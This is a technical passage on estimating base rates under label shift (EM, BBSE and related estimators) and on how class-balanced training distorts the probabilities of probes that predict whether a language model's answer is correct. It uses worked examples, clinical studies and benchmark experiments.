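The base rate can also be estimated from summaries of the scores other than the count above a cutoff. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, study a ratio estimator that works with any function of the inputs whose average differs between the two classes. If the function is the probe's output, the estimate for the example is (0.633 − 0.544)/(0.767 − 0.544) = 0.40, where 0.633 is the mean output on the target, 0.544 is the mean on wrong answers, and 0.767 is the mean on correct answers. This is the formula for the mean output under label shift, solved for π′.

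These methods would give the same estimate from an infinite sample, but their estimates can differ when the sample is finite. If the source rates are known exactly and there are 500 ungraded target answers, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 0.047 for EM and 0.053 for the cutoff between middle and low scores. The cutoff discards some of the evidence by treating high and middle scores alike. Garg and colleagues attribute the lower precision of BBSE to this loss of information. The loss can be larger for a probe with many score levels.

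### What the probe must get right

Garg and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the EM estimate approaches the true base rate as the target sample grows if the classifier is calibrated on the source and its confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible exactly when TPR and FPR differ. A calibrated probe meets a version of this condition that uses its probabilities directly, unless it gives every answer the same score. In that case, every adjusted output equals q, so EM never moves from its starting value. Lecestre (2025), in *Robust Label Shift Quantification*, describes the target data as a mixture of the classes, whose proportions can be recovered only if the class distributions differ.

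BBSE does not need a calibrated probe, because it uses the probe's measured error rates rather than its probabilities. EM does need one, as a variant of an example from Garg and colleagues shows. Suppose half the source answers are correct and a probe classifies both correct and incorrect answers with 80% accuracy, but gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of the calibrated 0.8 and 0.2. If only 20% of the target answers are correct, 32% will get the higher score. BBSE estimates the correct base rate, (0.32 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.20. EM treats the scores as calibrated, solves 0.1 + 0.8q = 0.32, and estimates 0.275. EM's error is proportional to the miscalibration and to the size of the shift.

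A constant bias in the scores can be worse than overconfidence. Suppose the three-score probe outputs 0.90, 0.75 and 0.375 instead of 0.875, 0.70 and 0.318, a shift of only 0.25 in log-odds. Its mean output on the source is now 0.74, while 70% of the answers are correct. If EM is then run on fresh data from the same source, with π set to 0.70, its estimate rises to 0.87 even though the true base rate is still 0.70. This happens because EM treats the excess in the scores as evidence of more correct answers, and each round starts from the previous round's inflated estimate.

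Alexandari and colleagues deal with this in two ways. Before running EM, they recalibrate the classifier on held-out source data with a method that includes a separate bias for each class. The popular alternative, temperature scaling, divides all log-odds by one constant. That can cure overconfidence, but they found that it often leaves the average prediction different from the true class frequency. With two classes, their method is the same as Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept:

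new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

They also set π to the average of the calibrated outputs on held-out source data, rather than the share of correct labels, and prove that only this choice keeps EM at its starting point when nothing has shifted. In the biased example, the estimate would stay at 0.74 instead of rising to 0.87. For a logistic-regression probe fitted in the ordinary way, the two values of π match on the training data. They can differ a lot if the probe was trained with balanced classes, because it is then fitted to a base rate near 50% whatever the true share of correct answers.

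Esuli and colleagues give the most thorough criticism of EM. They found that with two classes and a calibrated classifier, EM improved both the estimated class frequencies and the probabilities. With uncalibrated two-class classifiers it made the estimated frequencies worse, and with ten or more classes it did harm even when the classifier was calibrated. EM also helped less when the shift was small. A correctness probe has only two classes, so the concern about calibration applies to it but the one about many classes does not. Esuli and colleagues drew their test samples by class, which guarantees label shift, so their favourable two-class results apply only under label shift.

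They also point out that EM works only on a whole batch. A system that answers one question at a time would have to estimate π′ from its recent traffic, and if that traffic mixes trivia with mathematics, the estimate will be an average that may be wrong for both.

### Alternatives to EM

Several newer estimators are designed to keep EM's precision without its dependence on calibration. Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *ELSA*, choose a function of the inputs and reweight the source classes until its average matches its average on the target data, which only requires solving a linear system. The estimate remains consistent even if the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, derives an estimator with the smallest possible large-sample variance in a family that includes EM and the confusion-matrix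 methods. In Chow's experiments, its advantage was largest when target samples far outnumbered source samples, which is common for probes because ungraded answers are easy to collect.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, object that EM needs every probability to be accurate because it averages them all in each round. Their method, LEIP, counts predicted classes instead. It starts with the classifier's most confident predictions and takes their class frequencies as a first estimate. It then goes through the remaining predictions from most to least confident, adjusts each one using the current estimate, and adds the resulting class to the count. Finally, it adjusts all the original predictions using the finished estimate and counts again. LEIP beat EM on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

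This success may not carry over to correctness probes. LEIP assumes that the classifier is confident about most inputs and almost always right about those, and the three-score probe doesn't meet this assumption. Under Zhang and colleagues' default rule, LEIP would start with the half of the target answers that have the most confident predictions. All of these have high or middle scores, so LEIP would count every one as correct and put the base rate at 1.00. The next adjustment would multiply the probability of a wrong answer by zero, so LEIP would count every remaining answer as correct too, and its final estimate would still be 1.00, while the true rate is 0.40. Zhang and colleagues advise a different threshold for classifiers that are very inaccurate on some class, but a method that counts predicted classes is still a poor match for a probe whose middle scores give no evidence of whether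 an answer is correct.

All of these estimators assume label shift, meaning that correct and wrong answers each look the same as before. If that assumption fails, they can all be badly wrong, though they make better use of the scores when it holds.

### When wrong answers look confident

Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 40% and wrong answers start to get higher scores. Their probabilities of getting a high, middle or low score change from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while those for correct answers stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This could happen in a domain where the model has learned many popular misconceptions, if its activations for a misconception resemble those for a fact.

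High scores now make up 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 54% of the answers, middle scores 30% and low scores 16%. BBSE gives (0.84 − 0.5)/0.4 = 0.85, and EM converges to 0.85 as well. The model has become much less accurate, and both methods report that it has become more accurate. The correction then raises scores that were already too high:

| Original score | Share of target answers | Correct on target | Score after correction |
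|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 54% | 44% | 0.944 |
| 0.70 | 30% | 40% | 0.850 |
| 0.318 | 16% | 25% | 0.531 |

ECE rises from 0.33 to 0.45. The average corrected score is 0.85, which equals the estimated base rate, as it always does once EM has converged. Esuli and colleagues prove that a calibrated classifier must have this property, but note that a classifier can have it without being calibrated.

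The error occurs because the new wrong answers are indistinguishable from a mix of 75% old correct answers and 25% old wrong ones. Both methods count that 75% as correct, which gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85. If the mix were half and half, the estimate would be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70, the old base rate. The scores would then have the same distribution as on the source, and the unlabelled data would contain no sign that accuracy had fallen by 30 points.

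### When covariate shift drives the estimate to zero

In the covariate-shift example, answers with each of the three scores are correct as often as before, but the scores now occur with shares of 5%, 15% and 80%, and accuracy is again 40%. The unadjusted probe is perfectly calibrated. EM's successive estimates of the base rate are 0.40, 0.19, 0.08 and 0.04, and they continue towards 0. In the limit, every corrected score is 0 and ECE is 0.40.

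The first of these estimates is correct. It is the average of the unadjusted outputs, which Tasche gives as the natural estimator under covariate shift. The later rounds make the estimate wrong because they treat the scarcity of high scores as evidence that the scores are too high.

A single round of EM is right if covariate shift holds for the scores, while running it to convergence is right under label shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) points out that any method that is reliable under one of these assumptions must be wrong under the other, since the same unlabelled data can fit both.

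### Checking whether label shift fits

Unlabelled scores can sometimes show that the label shift assumption is false, and they do so more often when they provide more quantities to check against it. A single cutoff provides only the positive rate, which BBSE uses to estimate the one unknown, the base rate. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5, any positive rate between 50% and 90% fits some base rate exactly, so only a rate outside that range suggests that the assumption is false.

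The covariate-shift example does give a warning. Its positive rate is 20%, so the formula returns (0.20 − 0.5)/0.4 = −0.75, which is impossible. But the ratio estimator of Vaz and colleagues replaces negative values with 0, as implementations of BBSE also do with negative class weights, so it is worth checking the value before it is trimmed. EM averages probabilities, so it never produces an impossible value. The corresponding warning sign for EM is an estimate that ends up at 0 or 1.

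With three score levels, we can also check the share of middle scores. These scores are equally common among correct and wrong answers, so they should make up 30% of the answers at any base rate. In the covariate-shift example they make up only 15%, which is more than three standard errors below 30% in a sample of 100 answers. In the misconception example they make up exactly 30%, and the fitted base rate of 0.85 also reproduces the other two shares exactly, even though it is off by 45 points.

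Continuous scores allow stricter tests. Splitting them into ten bins leaves eight independent comparisons after fitting the base rate, and a chi-squared test can combine these. Vaz and colleagues provide a formal test of whether the distribution of a chosen function of the inputs has stayed the same within each class. Lipton and colleagues describe a two-sample check, which tests whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. For a probe, this check would compare the target scores with source scores reweighted so that correct answers make up the estimated share.

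Another check is to compare estimates of π′ from probes at different layers. Under label shift, the estimates should agree apart from sampling error, so a large disagreement is evidence against label shift. This might reveal the misconceptions if they resemble facts at one layer but not at another. If they resemble facts in every activation, no test on unlabelled data can detect them, however large the sample.

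These tests are easy to confuse with tests for a change in the base rate. Saerens and colleagues compare the likelihood at the EM estimate with the likelihood at π, and advise correcting the outputs only if the difference is significant, because needless correction slightly reduced accuracy in their simulation. In the label-shift example, 100 answers would usually be enough for a significant result. But this test assumes label shift, as does Lipton and colleagues' result that the class frequencies are unchanged if and only if the distribution of predictions is unchanged. A significant result shows that the scores have changed, but not whether the correction is appropriate.

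*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) warns that adapting a classifier without evidence for the assumed kind of shift risks making it worse. A failed goodness-of-fit test is a good reason not to use the EM correction, but a passed test is only weak evidence for using it, particularly when the probe has few distinct scores or the sample is small.

### The precision of a small graded sample

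Grading a random sample of the target answers estimates π′ without any assumption about the shift. If n answers are graded, the standard error is √(π′(1−π′)/n). When π′ is 0.40, that is 0.07 for 50 answers and 0.05 for 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many graded answers.

An error of 0.07 in the base rate is tolerable for most purposes. Under label shift, correcting the three-score probe to 0.47 instead of 0.40 leaves an ECE of about 0.05, compared with 0.233 without correction. Very low accuracies are harder to estimate. If the model is right 6.6% of the time, as Qwen3-14B is on SimpleQA-Verified, a sample of 50 will contain about three correct answers and has a 3% chance of containing none. The correction applies on the log-odds scale, where the standard error of the estimate is about 0.57, twice as large as at an accuracy of 0.40.

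Ungraded answers are less informative than graded ones even when label shift holds. With the three-score probe, EM needs about 230 ungraded answers to match the precision of 50 graded ones, and about 460 to match 100. Using them may still be worthwhile, since they take only computing time to generate. But Vaz and colleagues prove that unlimited ungraded target data cannot make up for a limited source sample, because the source sample limits how precisely the probe's error rates can be estimated. If a source sample of 1,000 graded answers supplies the TPR and FPR for the cutoff between middle and low, the standard error of the cutoff method cannot fall below 0.045. Grading 120 target answers would give the same standard error.

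Graded answers are most valuable as a check on the assumption. For the three examples in which accuracy falls to 40%, the possible estimates compare as follows:

| What changed | Accuracy on a large graded sample | Mean unadjusted output | EM estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Covariate shift | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Wrong answers look confident | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

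With 50 grades, the graded accuracy would usually lie between 0.26 and 0.54, which is enough to tell these cases apart. If it is close to the EM estimate, label shift is a reasonable working assumption, and Vaz and colleagues show how to combine graded and ungraded answers into a more precise estimate. If it is close to the mean output, it is probably best not to adjust the scores. If it is close to neither, both assumptions are doubtful, but the graded accuracy can still be useful. In the misconception example, applying the Bayes correction with the true rate of 0.40 instead of EM's 0.85 reduces ECE from 0.33 to 0.14.

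Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, describes a more direct test that uses individual grades. The test starts with a product of 1 and, after each graded answer, multiplies the product by the corrected model's probability for the outcome divided by the original model's. If the original model is right, the chance that the product ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks it. The analyst can therefore grade answers one at a time and stop as soon as the product passes 20.

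Choi's experiments use regression, but the arithmetic for a probe is simple. If an answer scored 0.875 turns out to be wrong, the original probe gave that outcome a probability of 0.125, and the probe corrected to a base rate of 0.40 gave it 0.333. The product therefore grows by a factor of 0.333/0.125, or about 2.7. If the answer is correct, the product shrinks by a factor of 0.76. Under label shift, Choi's approximation implies that about 20 graded answers should be enough to confirm the correction. In the misconception example, where the correction is to 0.85, the product shrinks on average with every answer and would typically be around 0.001 after 20 answers.

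The analyst must choose the correction before seeing the grades, so graded answers used to choose it can't also count towards the test. The guarantee also assumes that the original probe was calibrated on its source, since a correction might otherwise pass by repairing miscalibration that was already there. Choi stresses that passing the test supports the correction over no correction but doesn't show that its size is right. In the label-shift example, a correction to 0.50 would pass after about 23 answers on average, nearly as quickly as a correction to the true value of 0.40.

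## What balanced training does to a probe's probabilities

EM and graded samples are both ways to estimate a base rate after the probe is trained. Researchers often change the share of correct answers earlier, when they train the probe. If a model answers most training questions correctly, they discard some of the correct answers (undersampling), duplicate wrong ones (oversampling), or give each wrong answer more weight in the training loss, usually until the two classes have equal total weight. The resulting probe estimates how likely an answer is to be correct in a hypothetical dataset where half the answers are correct.

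### The effective prior

Suppose each correct answer has weight w₁ in the loss and each wrong answer has weight w₀. Among answers with the same activation, let a fraction η be correct. The best output p for these answers minimizes

−w₁·η·ln p − w₀·(1−η)·ln(1−p)

Setting the slope to zero gives

p/(1−p) = (w₁/w₀) × η/(1−η)

Weighting therefore multiplies the odds by the same number for every activation. Undersampling and oversampling have the same effect on average, where w₁/w₀ is the rate at which correct answers enter the training set divided by the rate at which wrong answers do.

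The overall odds of a correct answer in the dataset change from π/(1−π) to (w₁/w₀)·π/(1−π). The base rate corresponding to these new odds is the effective prior, which the probe's outputs reflect. Full balancing sets w₁/w₀ to (1−π)/π, so the effective odds are 1 and the effective prior is 0.5 for any π.

For the three-score probe, trained where 70% of answers are correct, balancing has this effect:

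| Score | How much likelier among correct answers | Balanced output | Correct on source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 times | 0.75 | 87.5% |
| Middle | equally likely | 0.50 | 70% |
| Low | 0.2 times | 0.167 | 31.8% |

The balanced probe has an ECE of 0.15 on its own source, compared with zero for the ordinary probe. A system that used the balanced probe and delivered only answers scored 60% or more would withhold the whole middle group, although 70% of those answers are correct.

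Balanced training makes a probe underconfident on datasets where the model is usually right and overconfident on datasets where the model is usually wrong. For example, Qwen3-14B is right 6.6% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified, but a balanced probe would give an answer a 50% probability of being correct if its activation carried no evidence either way.

### Correcting the intercept

Balancing is a deliberate label shift, so the Bayes correction undoes it:

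corrected log-odds = output log-odds + logit(π) − logit(effective prior)

After full balancing, the last term is zero. When π is 0.70, the correction adds 0.85 to the log-odds of every score, which raises a score of 0.75 back to 0.875.

Political scientists usually cite King and Zeng (2001), *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, for this correction. Researchers in that field may collect every case of a rare event, such as a war, but only a sample of the other cases. Elkan (2001) gives the equivalent formula for classifiers. The statistics package Zelig implements King and Zeng's method and corrects the intercept by default once the user enters the true share of events. It also accepts a range for that share, which would help someone who knows a model's accuracy only roughly. If accuracy is between 30% and 50%, a score of 0.75 from a probe trained on balanced data corresponds to a probability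 between 0.56 and 0.75.

Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derived a correction of this kind for models trained on artificially balanced data. They tested it in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated, and the correction generally made them much better calibrated without changing how well they ranked patients.

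The formula is exact only if the probe can represent the true log-odds and has enough data to learn them. A linear probe with a penalty on its weights may learn somewhat different weights after balancing, and changing the intercept won't undo that. It is safer to refit the intercept on source answers in their original proportions and then check a reliability diagram.

The formula also fails for SMOTE, a popular form of oversampling that creates artificial examples. SMOTE picks a minority-class example and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, then adds a new point somewhere on the line between them. This changes the distribution of activations within the class as well as the class frequencies.

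### Reporting evidence without a base rate

One advantage of balancing is that the probe's log-odds equal the log-likelihood ratio, ln(f₁(h)/f₀(h)), which measures how much more common the activation is among correct answers than among wrong ones. With an unbalanced probe, getting this ratio requires subtracting the log-odds of the effective prior. Users of a balanced probe can directly add the log-odds of whatever base rate they expect. A high score from the three-score probe has a log-likelihood ratio of 1.10, which gives a probability of 0.67 for a user whose model is right 40% of the time and 0.98 for one whose model is right 95% of the time.

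Speaker-recognition systems, which compare two voice recordings, have long reported log-likelihood ratios for this reason. A bank checking a customer's identity and a court weighing an intercepted call start from very different odds that the voices match, and the software can't determine either.

However, reporting scores in this way doesn't require balanced data. An ordinary probe gives the same log-likelihood ratio once its user subtracts logit(π) from its logit. The benefit of such scores is therefore a reason to publish the effective prior alongside the probe. The form of the number also matters, because a reader who sees "+1.10" has to ask what to do with it, whereas a reader who sees "0.75" will probably take it for the chance that the answer is right.

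### The clinical evidence

The best evidence on balancing comes from medicine, where researchers often balance their data because the events they predict are rare. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant; 19.2% of the tumours in the training data were malignant. They trained models on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 for every model. To measure calibration, they estimated the constant that had to be added to each model's log-odds to calibrate them overall on the test data. It was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The corrections for the balanced models are close to the −1.44 that theory predicts, which is the log-odds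 of 19.2%.

They also ran simulations in which 30%, 10% or 1% of patients had the event. Balanced models again needed constants close to the log-odds of these shares, and refitting the intercept on the original data brought the median error to within 0.07 of zero. The one exception was a model with 24 predictors trained on the roughly 25 events and 25 non-events that remained after undersampling.

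A correctness probe on an easy dataset has the opposite problem, because the outcome it predicts is common. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar case among its ten clinical datasets, where the task is to predict whether sepsis patients will survive their hospital stay, and 92.6% did. Balancing left AUROC at 0.70 but raised the Brier score from 0.067 to about 0.225. The balanced models needed a constant of about 2.53, which matches the log-odds of 92.6%. Across all ten datasets, balancing did not systematically improve AUROC, and it made the Brier score worse.

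One reason so many people think balancing helps is that they judge a classifier at a cutoff of 50%. At that cutoff, van den Goorbergh and colleagues' unbalanced models detected only about 30% of malignant tumours, while the balanced ones detected 69% to 75%. But lowering the unbalanced models' cutoff to 19.2% worked about as well and left their probabilities unchanged. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, also argues that resampling improves measures such as recall by moving the operating point.

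Later work disagrees about how serious the harm is. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) take the harsher view in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They simulated 18 scenarios with six learning algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines, and found that models trained without balancing were always at least as well calibrated as those trained with it. Recalibration did not always fix the balanced models, so it may not fix a non-linear probe trained on balanced data either.

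*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) is less critical of SMOTE. In its experiments with ensembles of decision trees, SMOTE worsened calibration only slightly and usually improved ranking enough to outweigh that loss, but the damage from undersampling grew steeply with the imbalance. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* (2023) reports that resampling improved overall performance but distorted the probabilities, and argues that such models can still be useful when the task is only to identify low-risk and high-risk patients.

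Linear probes are most like the logistic regressions, for which the evidence is clear and the repair is easy. But probes have many more inputs than clinical models, so losing data may hurt them more. Undersampling would have cut Xi and colleagues' 9,987 training answers to about 5,300, or roughly one for each of their probe's 5,120 weights. The loss matters less for simpler probes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed only 2,560 trivia questions to match the performance they got with their full training set of 48,540.

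### A loss weight that sets the prior

Some researchers weight the classes without giving them equal total weight. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on the answers that reasoning models reach before settling on a final one. Most of these answers were correct on the easier datasets, so the researchers multiplied the loss on each correct answer by w·α, where w is the number of wrong training answers divided by the number of correct ones, and α is a setting they chose separately for each probe.

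The factor w cancels the base rate, so the effective odds are

α × (1−π)/π × π/(1−π) = α

and the effective prior is α/(1+α), whatever the dataset. An α of 1 is full balancing. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model, the chosen values were:

| Dataset | α | Effective prior | Correct in training data | α that would keep the true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.0 | 0.75 | 71% | 2.4 |
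| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.0 | 0.67 | 77% | 3.3 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 0.3 | 0.23 | 35% | 0.54 |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.7 | 0.41 | 44% | 0.79 |

So α mostly undoes the class balancing done by w. The pattern extends beyond this model. In 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset for which Zhang and colleagues list the share of correct answers, the effective prior is closer to that share than 0.5 is. This probably helps explain the low calibration errors they report on each probe's own dataset, which are 0.03 to 0.10 for this model. With α fixed at 1, the GSM8K and MATH probes would have had an effective prior of 50% on datasets where the model was right more than 70% of the time.

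The match is loose because the probes were selected mainly by validation accuracy, which depends only on whether each score falls above or below 0.5. The three-score probe would have the same accuracy on its source with any α between 1 and 5, or any effective prior between 0.50 and 0.83. The search also stopped at α = 3.0, a prior of 0.75. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 84% of its intermediate answers right on MATH, so keeping that base rate would have required an α of 5.4.

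AIME shows how a mismatched prior can help by luck. The training problems date from 1983 to 2024 and the test problems from 2025. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the test answers were correct, compared with 35% in training. Unweighted training would have given the probe a prior of 35% and balanced training 50%, but the chosen α gave 23%, which happened to be closer to the test rate. The probe's ECE of 0.10 is about the size of the remaining gap, though 323 answers to 30 problems is a small sample.

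The choice of α also changes the probability that a cutoff corresponds to. Zhang and colleagues used the MATH probe to stop the model's reasoning once an intermediate answer scored above 0.85, which saved about 24% of the tokens and left accuracy almost unchanged. With α at 2.0, a score of 0.85 corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 on data like the training set. With α at 1, it would correspond to 0.95, and the model would have reasoned longer at the same cutoff.

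### Scores that are not probabilities

Some researchers accept that balancing distorts the probability scale and use only the ranking. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, asked models to judge their own answers to mathematics problems and trained probes on the activations at the point of the verdict. They report no calibration measure because they oversampled the minority class for one type of probe and used balanced class weights for the other, without recalibrating afterwards. They wanted to choose which 5% of answers a person should review, which requires only a ranking. With 5% of answers reviewed, ranking by the probes caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than ranking by the models' own verdict probabilities.

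Anyone who read these probes' scores as probabilities would be badly misled. Qwen2.5 7B was right on 95% of its GSM8K training answers, and Llama 3.1 8B on 69% of its MATH training answers. If balanced training worked as the theory says, a score of 0.50 from Qwen's probe would mean a 95% chance that the answer is correct, while the same score from Llama's probe would mean a 69% chance.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving their difference-of-means score as a distance from the midpoint between the two class averages. They never convert it to a probability with σ, and they evaluate it by AUROC.

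A score of zero is evidence for neither outcome if the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, with averages equally far above and below zero. The log-likelihood ratio is then the score times the distance between the two averages, divided by the variance. With averages at +1 and −1 and a variance of 1, a score of 0.5 has a log-likelihood ratio of 1. That gives a probability of 88% where the model is right 73.5% of the time, and 16% where it is right 6.6% of the time. If the scores of wrong answers had twice the standard deviation, a score of zero would favour a correct answer by about 1.4 to 1. Turning these scores into probabilities requires graded answers, and the share of those answers that are correct becomes the effective prior.

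### Why balancing does not make a probe robust

A balanced probe may look neutral, and therefore safer to use in a new domain. In fact it assumes a base rate of 50% just as firmly as an ordinary probe assumes its own. The three-score probe again shows the consequences, measured by ECE on the target:

| Change from the 70% source | Ordinary probe | Balanced probe | Either probe, corrected to the target's base rate |
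|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift to 40% | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Label shift to 95% | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Covariate shift to 40% | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Wrong answers look confident, 40% | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Without a correction, balancing helps when the new base rate is closer to 50% than to the old base rate. It also limits the worst case under label shift, since no base rate is more than 50 percentage points from 50%. The last column is the same for both probes because they give the same outputs once corrected to the same base rate. A user who applies the correction therefore gains nothing from balancing.

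Under covariate shift, the user of a balanced probe needs the source's base rate, not the target's, to add back the 0.85 that balancing removed. If the probe's log-likelihood ratio is published without that base rate, users can't make this correction and have to assume label shift instead.

Balancing can also fail to remove a shortcut when the training data come from several datasets. Suppose a researcher pools equal numbers of Qwen3-14B's answers to MATH-500 and SimpleQA-Verified. The model gets 94.4% of the first and 6.6% of the second right, so about half the pool is already correct and balancing it would change almost nothing. But a probe that only detected whether a question was mathematical would have an AUROC of 0.94 on the pool and 0.5 within either dataset. Balancing each dataset separately would make this shortcut useless in training, though it wouldn't make correct answers look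 alike across the two datasets.

A probe needs that similarity to transfer, and class weights can't supply it. When Gulati and Wunder moved their balanced probes between GSM8K and MATH, AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than for probes trained on the target dataset. A change in the base rate alone would not have lowered AUROC, so the probes' inputs must have differed between the datasets for correct answers, wrong answers or both. The models' numerical precision and the length limit on their replies also changed with the dataset, so the questions themselves may account for only part of the loss.

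## Experiments that change only the class frequencies

The three-score probe is perfectly calibrated on its source, and we know its error rates exactly. Neither is true of real classifiers, so researchers test the corrections on labelled data whose class frequencies they change themselves. They train a classifier on the source data, then build a test set by sampling at random within each class until the classes have the chosen proportions. This keeps the distribution of examples within each class the same, so label shift holds.

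The researchers know every label, so they can compare three sets of outputs: the raw ones, those corrected with estimated frequencies, and those corrected with the true new frequencies (the oracle). The difference in calibration error between the last two is due to estimating the frequencies. Any error that remains with the oracle comes from something other than the change in frequencies, usually miscalibration already present on the source data.

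### Choosing the new frequencies

Lipton and colleagues describe three ways to shift the class frequencies. Knock-out shift removes a fraction of one class from the training data. Tweak-one shift gives one class a chosen share and divides the rest equally among the others. Dirichlet shift draws all the shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls the severity of the shift. A large α gives nearly equal shares, and a small one gives most of the examples to a few classes.

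With only two classes, correct and wrong, the first two methods simply pick a base rate. Dirichlet shift draws the base rate at random. At α = 10 the rate is usually between 40% and 60%, at α = 1 every value is equally likely, and at α = 0.1 about three quarters of the draws are below 5% or above 95%.

These draws centre on equal class frequencies, which may be far from those of the source. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) centres them on the source frequencies instead. For a probe with a source base rate of 70%, this version would give base rates that average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at α = 10, 26 at α = 1 and 42 at α = 0.1.

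Most of these experiments draw examples with replacement, so an example can appear more than once. This raises ECE even if the class frequencies stay the same, because repeated examples make the chance gaps between confidence and accuracy larger. Iqbal and colleagues measured increases of 0.05 to 1.4 percentage points from resampling alone. For one model, the increase was 1.1 points on a dataset where a moderate shift added only 0.2. They therefore compared each shifted sample with an unshifted one drawn in the same way. Any experiment that reports ECE on resampled data needs a similar control.

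### Results on images and simulated data

Lipton and colleagues tested black-box shift estimation (BBSE) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, BBSE's error fell faster with more data than the error of an earlier kernel method, which they could not run on more than about 8,000 examples. They also removed half of the 5s and found that a test on the classifier's predictions detected the change more reliably than a test on the raw images. The test on predictions became more sensitive as the classifier improved.

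Their error bounds grow when a class is much more common in the target data than in the source data, so they advise collecting training data with equal class frequencies if one can choose which examples to label. This is a reason to collect more wrong answers from a model that is usually right. The advice doesn't apply to reweighting the answers one already has, because reweighting adds no information.

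Lipton and colleagues did not compare BBSE with EM. Alexandari and colleagues did, in 100 trials for each kind of shift on CIFAR-10. The table converts their median squared errors into the typical error in a class's estimated share, in percentage points, with 8,000 source examples for calibration and 8,000 target examples:

| Shift | EM, raw outputs | EM after temperature scaling | EM after bias-corrected scaling | BBSE, averaging raw outputs |
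|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (Dirichlet, α = 10) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Severe (Dirichlet, α = 0.1) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| One class raised to 90% | 1.95 | 2.06 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

After a mild shift in class frequencies, the choice of method hardly matters. After a severe shift, EM is the worst method on raw outputs but the best once each class's outputs have had a separate bias correction. Temperature scaling barely helps EM when the shift is severe.

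ECE, the usual calibration measure, would not have predicted this. On unshifted CIFAR-10 data, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 2.7% to 1.0%, almost as low as the 0.9% after bias-corrected scaling. This version of ECE covers only the class the model ranks first, so it can miss a constant bias towards some classes. Alexandari and colleagues found that the log-likelihood of the true labels was a better guide to how much a calibration method would help EM. A simpler check for a correctness probe is to compare its mean output with the share of correct answers on held-out source data.

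Their experiment on photographs of retinas is the closest to a correctness probe's problem. In the source data, 73% of the eyes were healthy and the rest had one of four grades of disease. The researchers changed the healthy share to 50% or 90%. With 1,500 examples for calibration, EM on raw outputs raised accuracy by 2.2 points at 50% and 1.6 points at 90%, while EM after bias-corrected scaling raised it by 4.6 and 3.7 points.

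In the same experiment, EM failed badly when its source prior was wrong. The gains above came from setting the prior to the classifier's mean output. When Alexandari and colleagues instead used the true label frequencies after temperature scaling, EM reduced accuracy by about 65 points at a healthy share of 50% and 92 points at 90%. After bias-corrected scaling, the two priors gave the same results because the mean output matched the label frequencies.

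However, a regularized version of BBSE was more accurate than EM on CIFAR-100 after a mild shift, when both methods had 10,000 examples. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so there were few examples of each, a problem that a two-class probe does not have.

Garg and colleagues tested their explanation that BBSE is less precise because it discards information. Across their experiments, EM on a calibrated classifier had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE's, with the largest advantage after extreme shifts. When they ran EM on a classifier that kept only the predicted class, the advantage disappeared. In a simulation with two overlapping bell curves, sorting the true probabilities into more bins made EM steadily more accurate. They warn that with real data, more bins can cause overfitting because each bin has fewer labelled examples for calibration.

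Podkopaev and Ramdas studied prediction sets, lists of classes meant to include the true one with a chosen probability. In a three-class simulation, they changed the class frequencies from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Uncorrected sets did not include the true class with the chosen probability, even though the classifier was the best possible one for the source distribution. Sets corrected with BBSE's estimates did nearly as well as sets corrected with the true frequencies. On wine-quality data, where the researchers had to train an imperfect classifier, correcting with the estimates again helped but did slightly worse than correcting with the true frequencies.

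### Estimating calibration error without target labels

Under label shift, one can also estimate how miscalibrated a classifier is on the target data without any target labels. LaSCal, a 2024 method, does this and then chooses the recalibration that minimizes the estimated error.

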